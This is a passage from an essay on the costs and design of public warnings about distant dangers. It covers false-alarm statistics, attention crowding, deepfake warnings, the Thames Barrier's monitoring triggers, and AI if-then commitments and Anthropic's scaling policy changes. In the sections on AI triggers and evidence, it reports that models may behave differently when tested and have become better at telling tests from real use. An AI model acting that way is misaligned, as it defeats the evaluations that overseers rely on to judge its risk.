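The comparison is useful because it includes people who did not prepare. If everyone prepares and nothing goes wrong, the warning may have worked or it may have been a false alarm. A group that wants credit for preventing a harm should therefore record the faults it finds beforehand, or compare its results with those of someone who did nothing. No real comparison was possible for the ozone layer, so NASA's simulation of a world without regulation served as a substitute.

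People may learn the wrong habit of waiting even from a correct account of the Y2K repairs. Someone who did nothing in 1999 might believe that experts solved the problem or that it never existed, but either way, waiting turned out fine for them.

### How many alarms are false

The year-2000 problem is only one case. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner collected 88 supposed overreactions from critics' writings and from interviews for *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Hansen and Tickner accepted only four of the 88 as false alarms in an updated account, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2013.

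They required that regulators had taken measures against a suspected risk and that later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. The table gives their verdicts on all 88 cases.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
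| The remedy might create another risk | 6 | Banning nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

These conditions suit a study of regulation, but they leave out false alarms that only frightened the public. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism was probably the most damaging false alarm on the list. Although many British parents stopped using the vaccine, the claim doesn't count as one of the four because health authorities kept recommending it. The supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer isn't counted either, for the same reason.

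The share of false alarms is higher on a different count. Among only the 28 real risks and the four false alarms, one alarm in eight was false. If all 11 unregulated alarms were also false, the share would be 15 in 43, or about a third. That is too high, because some of the 11 were real dangers, such as the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured thousands of women. The true share for these 43 cases is therefore between the two figures, and including the 32 undecided cases could raise or lower it.

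Some of the verdicts are also doubtful. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomes the attempt to count but objects that the original study used questionable criteria and labelled many uncertain risks as real. The objection applies to the flavouring monosodium glutamate, which Hansen and Tickner list as a real risk but American regulators classify as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner also make mistakes in the other direction. They call the link between mad cow disease and its human form undecided, although more than 170 people in Britain had died of the human form by 2013. A 2024 review for the World Health Organization has since found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

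The 88 cases can't show what share of all warnings are false, because the researchers looked only at warnings that critics had attacked. But critics are an unreliable guide, since the supposed false alarms included global warming, ozone depletion, and lung cancer from secondhand smoke. Hansen and Tickner think some of this mislabeling was deliberate, because companies had recruited scientists and media experts to cast doubt on evidence against their products. A group may therefore lose credibility even if its warning is true, and waiting for better evidence only partly protects it.

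Three of the four false alarms mainly cost money. The exception was the American response to swine flu in 1976. In January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, and experts believed a new strain always led to a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. One adviser proposed stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but other officials thought distributing it would then take too long.

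About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the government suspended the programme in December. Doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths, and vaccinated people seemed more likely to get it. The flu never came back. The episode led to better disease surveillance, but the government later paid $83 million in compensation. Most of the damage came from vaccinating 40 million people before anyone knew whether the virus would spread, and little of it came from the warning itself.

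The number of false alarms worth accepting depends on how harmful they are compared with missed dangers. The American National Academies describe a 1978 proposal by Talbot Page to weigh the harm and probability of a false alarm against those of a missed danger. If a miss does twenty times as much harm as a false alarm, it is worth acting whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. The National Academies also note that this approach can underestimate the harm of acting on a false alarm. It may leave out what else people could have done with the money, and any new risk that the remedy creates. Removing nitrites from cured meat, for example, could increase the risk of botulism. Anyone deciding whether to publicise a danger should also count lost trust among the harms of a false alarm.

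### Whether distant dangers crowd out present ones

Some critics think a warning about the distant future does harm even if it is true, because it draws attention away from people who need help now. They suspect that this distraction suits AI companies. According to a commentary in The Wire Science, the people who build and profit from AI lead the calls to focus on its threat to humanity's existence. One reason, it suggests, is that talking about a hypothetical threat requires less sacrifice than dealing with the harm AI already does.

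Hoes and Gilardi tested whether this distraction happens in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others about its immediate effects on society, and others about its benefits. The researchers then asked how much various risks worried them.

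Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Every group worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the result, goes further and recommends assuming that claims of distraction are false unless there is evidence for them.

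The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the charge. But participants could say they were very worried about everything without giving anything up. A newspaper has a limited number of pages, and a parliamentary committee that spends a day on one subject can't spend it on another. Reading a few headlines is also very different from following a public debate for years.

Research on climate change suggests that a new threat can draw attention away from an older one without making people worry less about it. Some psychologists have proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new fear pushes out an older one. Elke Weber reported an early example in which Argentine farmers worried less about the climate as they became more worried about politics. The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger test. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed British residents in 2019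 and again in June 2020, and found no fall in their concern about climate change. In 2023 Matthew Sisco and colleagues reported that public attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic rose, but that worry about it did not fall in the same way.

If this applies to technology, talk of a distant danger will seldom stop people caring about a present one, but it may take up time that journalists and officials would have spent on the present one. Politicians sometimes address both, as President Joe Biden did in his 2023 executive order on AI, which covered discrimination and fraud as well as the dangerous capabilities of future models. But one order can't show what else officials would have done.

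Problems may compete more for specialists' attention than for the public's, because there are few specialists. Nordmann made this complaint about ethicists, and Hanson makes a similar one about people who study the future. He told AI Impacts that AI risk takes up far too much of their effort. He would divide the work roughly by how likely each future is, giving some extra weight to extreme consequences. The strength of this objection depends on what the specialists would otherwise have studied and on how likely one thinks dangerous AI is, so surveys of the public can't settle it.

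Campaigners may instead find that a distant danger attracts too little attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about human extinction have not produced lasting public pressure on AI policy. They blame people's reluctance to think about death, difficulty grasping exponential growth, and the lack of any connection to people's own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised more concern. The team works for campaign and policy groups, so it has practical experience but also an interest in finding a message that works. A group that switches to these topics may draw attention to AI in general without making anyone better prepared for the danger it had in mind.

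### Warnings that made people doubt real videos

A warning can also change behaviour in unintended ways. Deepfakes are realistic computer-generated videos in which public figures appear to say things they never said. When journalists and officials began to worry about deepfakes, they urged voters to be more sceptical of political videos.

In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) report two online experiments in which they told some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The information made participants more likely to think that a video was fake, even when it was real, and did not make them better at recognising manipulated videos. A politician caught on camera could exploit this by calling the recording a deepfake.

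Warnings about political deepfakes may have done more harm in 2020 than the deepfakes themselves. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments from late that year with 5,724 Americans. Deepfake videos fooled people no more than false stories in other forms. Participants were more likely to doubt a scandal when it hurt their own party, regardless of the evidence. But video generators have improved greatly since then, so this result can't show how dangerous deepfakes are now.

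Later experiments give the finding some support. In *Do Content Warnings Help People Spot a Deepfake?*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues showed people five videos and told them that at least one was a deepfake. Only about 22% picked out only the deepfake, and most of the others wrongly called a real video a deepfake. In experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, published in 2024, Hoes and colleagues found that fact-checking and similar measures made people less likely to believe true statements as well as false ones.

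The evidence for the fear about politicians is weaker. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it on more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a true scandal as misinformation won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had seen it on video. So general suspicion of videos does not always help a liar. The experiments ran from 2020 to 2022, and voters may react differently now that convincing fakes are common.

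All these experiments measured people's reactions shortly after they read a warning about a danger that already existed in a weak form. If a technology is twenty years away, people have nothing to misjudge yet, so a warning about it should do little of this particular harm until the technology arrives. The harm may grow if publicity continues for years and people learn to distrust every related product, even the harmless ones.

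### When a warning attracts the wrong people

In a 2011 paper on information hazards, Bostrom described how true information can do harm. One type is the attention hazard, where drawing interest to a dangerous possibility makes harm more likely, even if the facts are already public. Someone who wants to cause harm has many possibilities to consider, most of which lead nowhere, and respected experts shorten the search when they announce which one frightens them most.

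Al-Qaeda is a rare documented case of warnings drawing a hostile group's interest to a weapon. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on a computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept expressing concern about them. The warnings did not give the group the ability to act, and it never managed to use such a weapon.

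Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 4% chance that careless laboratories will cause a disaster and a 1% chance that somebody will cause it deliberately. A public warning halves the risk from carelessness. If it also raises the risk of deliberate harm to 1.5%, the total falls from 5% to 3.5%, and the warning is worthwhile. If it raises the risk of deliberate harm to 4%, the total rises to 6%. Publicity is therefore safest when most of the danger comes from careful people who have overlooked something, and when nobody will be able to misuse the idea for many years.

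A warning can also inspire well-meaning people to develop the technology. Hanson welcomed this effect on potential developers, but people who fear advanced AI see it as harmful. Some of them think early writing about the danger of AI helped create the companies now building it.

There is strong evidence that warnings about AI had some influence on the founding of companies that build it. Shane Legg wrote about the dangers of machine intelligence before he co-founded DeepMind. In 2010 he and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky had helped to start. Elon Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's book on the dangers of superintelligence in 2014. The next year he helped to found OpenAI, partly because he did not want Google, which had bought DeepMind, to control the technology. Former OpenAI employees who were worried about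 safety founded Anthropic in 2021.

Altman himself wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was needling an opponent, and it suits him to suggest that his critics share responsibility. But he co-founded OpenAI, and the other evidence fits what he wrote.

It is much harder to say whether the warnings made advanced AI arrive sooner. Many important advances had other origins. In 2012, University of Toronto researchers won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network that ran on graphics chips made for video games. In 2017, Google researchers working on translation invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Large companies had commercial reasons to develop both. They would probably have moved more slowly without DeepMind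 and OpenAI, but nobody can say whether the delay would have been one year or ten.

The same writing also persuaded people to work on making AI safe. If it brought the point of no return three years closer but let that work begin ten years sooner, people gained seven years to find a response. If it brought that point ten years closer and the early work proved useless, they lost ten years. These numbers are guesses. I think the claim is right about why these companies began, but it remains unproven that the world would be safer if the early writers had kept quiet.

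### Making warnings less costly

When a danger doesn't occur, a group that warned of it loses less trust if it gave a probability than if it flatly predicted disaster. If a group gives each of ten unrelated dangers a 10% chance of occurring, about one should occur, and there is a 35% chance that none will. It would therefore lose little trust if none did, but the same result would ruin the reputation of a group that had flatly predicted all ten.

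There is some experimental support for this. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to use forecasts to decide whether to salt a town's roads. Slightly reducing false alarms did not make people follow the advice significantly more often, but adding the probability of frost did, and it also improved their decisions. Ugarov (2023) estimates that tornado warnings with stated probabilities would reduce deaths. People would probably spend more time sheltering in total, but the overall cost of that time would fall because they would choose better times to shelter.

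An estimated 10% chance of disaster from a future machine is usually one person's judgement, without the long record that supports a frost forecast. A group could repeat "10%" forever and never be proved wrong, so it needs to say what would show that it was mistaken, preferably something people can check within a few years. Molina and Rowland's warning about the ozone layer depended on CFCs reaching the stratosphere, and balloon flights in 1975 found them there. If the flights had found none, the alarm could have ended before anyone had spent much. Someone who warns about AI could similarly name the failures they expect by a given year and say how far their estimate would fall if none occurred.

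Stated conditions also help with the preparedness paradox. If a group says in advance what it expects to happen with and without a remedy, people can compare the result with those predictions. The predictions have to be specific, or the group could claim any quiet year as a success.

The simplest way to save attention is to warn fewer people. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, when forecasters warned whole counties, and values this time at $2.7 billion a year. In 2007 the National Weather Service began to warn only the area in a storm's expected path, which spared many people who were not in danger. The equivalent for a future technology is to start with the people who can act on the problem, as scientists did when they addressed laboratories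 and funders about mirror bacteria.

A narrower audience also reduces the chance that an idea reaches somebody who would misuse it. But a closed group can't change laws by itself, and it may miss errors that outsiders would notice. If the public later learns that experts kept a danger quiet, it may lose more trust than it would have after a false alarm. Even a small audience can include the wrong people. The early writing on AI risk had few readers, but some of them went on to found or invest in AI companies.

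## Agreeing in advance when to act

A group that warns of a distant danger can ask people to agree now on a specific response and on a trigger, an observable sign that would start it. People would hold the response back until the trigger appears.

People who disagree about a danger can often agree to act if a specific sign of it appears. Suppose acting would cost 8 units. Someone who gives the sign a 60% chance of appearing expects the agreement to cost 4.8, while someone who gives it a 2% chance expects it to cost 0.16. The sceptic expects to lose very little by agreeing, and the two can stop arguing about probabilities. But if the sign appears, the full 8 is due, and someone who agreed because the expected cost was so low may not keep the promise.

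### What a trigger needs

People on opposite sides must be able to agree on whether the sign has appeared. A measurable sign, such as the average water level passing a certain mark, mostly settles the question, but a phrase like "when the technology becomes dangerous" only postpones the dispute. Someone with access to the measurements, and preferably no motive to overlook the sign, also has to watch for it. The agreement has to name the response, who will carry it out and who will pay. If it says only that governments will take appropriate measures, they will still have nearly everything to decide when the sign appears.

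The sign must also leave enough time. If it appears in year s and everyone has already agreed on the response, the remedy is ready in year s + L. The sign is therefore early enough only if

s ≤ R − L.

If people still have to debate the response, the remedy is ready in year s + D + L, and the condition becomes

s ≤ R − L − D.

In the earlier invented example, people first saw the harm in year 10 and the remedy came three years too late. If they finish their three-year argument before year 10 and agree to start the five years of work when the harm first becomes visible, the remedy will be ready in year 15, at the point of no return, with no time to spare. If they check for the harm only every two years, they may not notice it until year 12, so they also have to subtract the interval between checks from the available time.

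A group can gain time by agreeing to act on a sign that appears before the harm does. Earlier signs are usually weaker evidence, so the group will more often act when it didn't need to. It can limit the unnecessary work by splitting the response, so that an early sign starts the design and a later one starts construction.

### The flood defences of the Thames

A flood in 1953 created the pressure for a barrier across the Thames in London. Planners chose the site in the late 1960s, work began in 1974, and the Queen opened the barrier in 1984 (The Greenwich Wire, 2026). Although the flood had made the danger obvious, London waited 31 years for its protection, and 21 of those years passed before construction started.

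The Thames Barrier's designers gave it a useful life of 60 years, based on early-1970s assumptions about the climate. *Climate Change Adaptation and Risk Management Case Studies* (2024), from the German development agency GIZ, gives a lead time of 20 to 30 years for another major change to the defences. Planning for that change ran from 2003 to 2009, and the first Thames Estuary 2100 Plan appeared in 2012.

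River walls upstream of the barrier hold back ordinary high tides, and the barrier closes against storm tides, which happen when a storm in the North Sea pushes extra water into the estuary. As the sea rises, ordinary tides will come over the walls more often unless the barrier closes for those too. If it closes too often, engineers won't have enough time to maintain it, so the plan limits closures to an average of 50 a year.

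The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) lists ten indicators that the agency checks every five years. They include sea level, extreme water levels, the condition of the walls, closures of the barrier, the number of people living behind it, and attitudes to flood risk. Every ten years the agency reviews the whole plan and can change the dates or switch to a different set of works.

According to the London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), the three most important values are the limit of 50 closures and two water levels that each have a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year: 5.24 metres at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, and 6.5 metres at the barrier. Engineers have to finish the relevant works before the river reaches these values, so waiting for the values to trigger the work would leave too little time. The agency instead projects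 when the river will reach each one and subtracts the time the work takes. It expects the present barrier to stop giving enough protection in 2070 and allows 30 years to replace or improve it, so it has to choose how by 2040. If ministers needed five years to debate the choice, they would have to start by 2035.

Observations of the river alone would be a poor substitute for these projections. The barrier closed 50 times between mid-2013 and mid-2014, but up to 2020 only two other years had seen more than ten closures, and the agency found no statistically significant increase. A trigger based on a single year would have gone off in 2014, mostly because of bad weather, while one that required a statistically clear rise might go off too late.

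How much warning a trigger gives also depends on how fast the sea rises. At Southend the sea rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, which would add 11 centimetres over thirty years. The highest official projection, which the agency adopted for its review, is a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, or an average of about 10 millimetres a year. If storm tides rise as fast as the average sea level, a trigger set 11 centimetres below the danger mark gives thirty years' warning at the recent rate but about ten at the projected one.

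### Keeping several routes open

All the routes in the plan start with maintenance and then higher walls downstream. After that, London could improve the existing barrier, extend its life by letting storm water spread over four marshes, build a new barrier nearer the sea, or build a barrier with locks, which could close on ordinary tides while still letting ships pass. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* now lists seven options, because some of these could go in more than one place. Four of the seven have very similar balances of costs and benefits, so there is little reason to pick one early.

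Land along the estuary is in great demand and planning takes years, so the agency intends to secure the rights to land for every option until it has chosen one. Landowners and councils bear some of the cost of keeping all the options open.

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues turned this kind of planning into a general method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), using the Rhine delta in the Netherlands as their example. A planner first identifies the conditions under which each measure would stop meeting its goal, called its adaptation tipping point, and then uses scenarios to estimate a range of dates when those conditions could arise. A higher wall might last until 2060 if the sea rises quickly and until 2100 if it rises slowly, but it fails at the same water level in both cases.

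The planner next draws the measures as lines on a diagram like an underground map, with stations for changing from one to another. A pathway is one route across the map. The planner chooses first steps that leave good routes open, and decides which signs to watch and what reading should prompt a change of line. The method suits people who can't agree on a forecast, because they can agree on the water level at which a wall fails without agreeing on when the sea will reach it.

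### What the ten-year review changed

The first full review moved several of the plan's deadlines.

| Step | Original plan | Updated plan |
|---|---|---|
| First raising of walls downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| First raising of walls upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choice of long-term option for the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Chosen option in operation | 2070 | 2070 |
| Second raising of walls upstream | 2100 | 2090 |

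The upstream deadline moved because the river will reach its limit sooner than the planners had thought. Brand and Haigh, in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, describe a model that simulates many possible futures, accounting for storm surges, forecast errors and the tidal cycles that make some years much worse than others. Its results helped bring the deadline forward by 15 years.

The choice of option moved because the agency decided that planning and approval would take longer, which raised L from 20 years to 30. The barrier's own deadline stayed at 2070. Downstream, the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* similarly keeps the 2040 deadline but raises the time needed for planning from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Even if building took no time, planning would have to start by 2030, and perhaps by 2025. The review also dropped the original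 plan's preference for two of the barrier options, because the alternatives now looked about as good.

The required heights of the walls did not change, only the dates. That makes it hard for anyone to relax the plan quietly.

The plan may still be running late. According to The Greenwich Wire, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. They expected closures to reach 50 a year by 2035, fifteen years before the upstream walls are due to be higher. A new barrier could take up to 30 years and cost at least £20 billion. If it takes 30 years, the decision must be made by 2030 to have it working by 2060, and a 2050 deadline would have required a decision in 2020. Thirty years is the upper end of the estimate and the report is second-hand, so deciding in 2040 may not be too late. The monitoring has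 still given decades of warning.

The response is the weaker part of the plan. Organisations and landowners other than the agency maintain 88% of the fixed defences. An act of 1879 lets the agency enforce repairs in London and recover the cost, but the agency has no such express power outside London. UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group* summarises a letter in which the plan's advisers asked the environment secretary to give the plan legal force in local planning and to find a long-term source of money. Without these, there might be nobody obliged to pay for the response, even if a sign appeared on time.

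### If-then commitments for AI

Tide gauges have measured the Thames for more than a century, and reading them doesn't change how the sea behaves. Triggers for AI lack such a long record of measurements, and AI systems may behave differently when they are being tested.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky's essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed that companies and governments commit in advance to act if a model has a certain dangerous ability. Certain protections must then be in place, and the developer will delay the model if the protections aren't ready. His main example was a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to prevent users from getting that help, and also stop thieves from copying the model and removing its restrictions.

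Karnofsky argues that someone who thinks such a model is decades away, like the sceptic above, can accept the commitment because it would slow nothing down until the ability appears. He also wanted companies to try out voluntary commitments first, so that later laws could copy what worked. Sixteen companies had already promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks of roughly this kind. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025, so he was not an impartial judge of how well companies would keep such promises.

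The timing rule is harder to satisfy here than on the Thames. If thieves steal a dangerous model soon after training, its developer cannot get it back, so R may come before the model goes on sale. Good security can take years to build, so the tests have to give warning while models are still well short of the dangerous ability.

Suppose reaching the dangerous level takes six times as much computing power as reaching the warning level, and the company tests after every fourfold increase. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning level at one test and has passed it by almost a factor of four at the next. Another 1.5-fold increase would then bring it to the dangerous level. If computing power grows tenfold a year, the company has about two months to finish its protections. More frequent tests would help, but even the full sixfold margin lasts only about nine months.

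### How much evidence to wait for

Companies can set triggers for themselves, but governments have to decide what evidence would justify a law. Evidence about the risks of AI arrives slowly while the systems change quickly. A government that acts on thin evidence may impose rules that turn out to be useless, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave people exposed. The *International AI Safety Report*, written for governments by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called this the "evidence dilemma" in its first full edition in January 2025. The 2026 edition kept the term and also reported that models had become better at telling tests from real use, which makes test results less reliable as evidence.

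This is Collingridge's dilemma on a shorter timescale. The first edition described two ways to ease it: protections that take effect when new evidence of danger appears, and rules that require developers to show a model is safe before releasing it. These place the burden of proof on opposite sides, so if a test is inconclusive, the developer may proceed under the first but must stop under the second.

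*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025), written by twenty researchers with quite different views of AI risk, argues that policy should follow evidence and that governments should do much more to produce it. It calls for developers to test models before release and disclose more about their safety practices, for governments to monitor harm afterwards, and for the law to protect outside researchers who look for faults. In 2024, several of these researchers had also called for a blueprint that matched possible conditions, such as a particular AI ability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses, which would in effect be a set of triggers.

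Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied to this way of thinking in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They accept that evidence should guide policy but object to requiring a high standard of proof before regulating at all. AI companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades asking for more research while the harm continued. Casper and colleagues therefore proposed 15 goals for rules meant mainly to bring out information, such as registering powerful models, documenting their risks and giving outsiders access. Regulators don't need proof of harm to adopt such rules, because the rules help them find out whether there is any.

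Both papers favour disclosure and outside scrutiny now, but they disagree about what a government should do about stricter rules in the meantime. Casper and colleagues make the stronger case when the harm is hard to reverse and the people who could measure it don't want to. Their examples are selective, however. Industries that asked for more evidence and were right tend to be forgotten, and a rule that demands proof of safety can keep a useful product off the market indefinitely. Rules that only produce information carry less risk on both counts. They also bring V forward, which helps whichever side is right about the danger.

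### How triggers fail

Anthropic has the longest record with such triggers. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Models with more dangerous abilities needed stronger protections, and Anthropic promised to pause training if it couldn't provide them in time.

Measuring the signs proved difficult. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model needed the third level of protection, but it applied that level because it could no longer rule out the need. This was a sensible response to uncertainty, and the protections were manageable. It is much harder to stop all training because a danger can't be ruled out. Anthropic later said that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the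 risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models existed by the time they came in.

Companies can also change the requirements as they approach them, whereas the agency on the Thames can move a date but does not change the height of the wall. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for that level, so that it no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders who might steal a model. The change may have been reasonable, since few companies can stop such people. But Anthropic wrote the standard it had to meet, and it made the change just before the standard was due to apply.

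The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of the policy took effect. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever adequate safeguards were missing. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026) report that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It would instead publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals it grades itself against, and regular Risk Reports on its models. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

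Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Governments had moved more slowly on safety than it had hoped, and had become keener on growth and competition. Some of the higher protections, such as security against a major state's hackers, were probably beyond any company acting alone. Its main argument was that if the careful developers stopped and the others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

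That argument can be right, but it depends on numbers nobody has. Suppose a careful company has a 1% chance of causing a disaster this year and two rivals have a 4% chance each. The combined chance is about 8.8%. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, that falls to 7.8%. If its absence makes the rivals more reckless, so that each has a 5% chance, the combined chance rises to 9.8%. Anthropic's reasoning depends on something like the second case, in which its presence at the front keeps the others safer, and the company has an obvious commercial interest in believing this.

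Critics replied that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic already had serious rivals when it made the promise, so competition in 2026 was no surprise. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, told Time magazine that he understood the change but feared that without clear thresholds, danger might build up gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm. He thought the revision showed that methods for assessing and reducing the risks were not keeping up with what the models could do. The new reports may well give outsiders more information than the old levels did, but the response attached to them is weaker.

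Anthropic relied on judgement rather than a clear line in a later document, *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026). The company wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could give significant help to well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements may be true, but outsiders have little way to check how much help would cross the threshold.

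Anthropic's pause in the summer of 2026 is some evidence that a company can stop without a binding promise, though the pause was short and partial. In September, Amodei called for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, to get around the problem that had undone the old promise. A company loses much less by pausing if its rivals have agreed to pause at the same sign. But each company has to know whether the others have seen the sign and stopped, so the agreement needs inspectors they all trust.

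A regulator could supply the inspectors and the penalties, as Koh and Sanguanmoo assume in their adaptive speed limits. Existing law does less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can still rewrite a threshold it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
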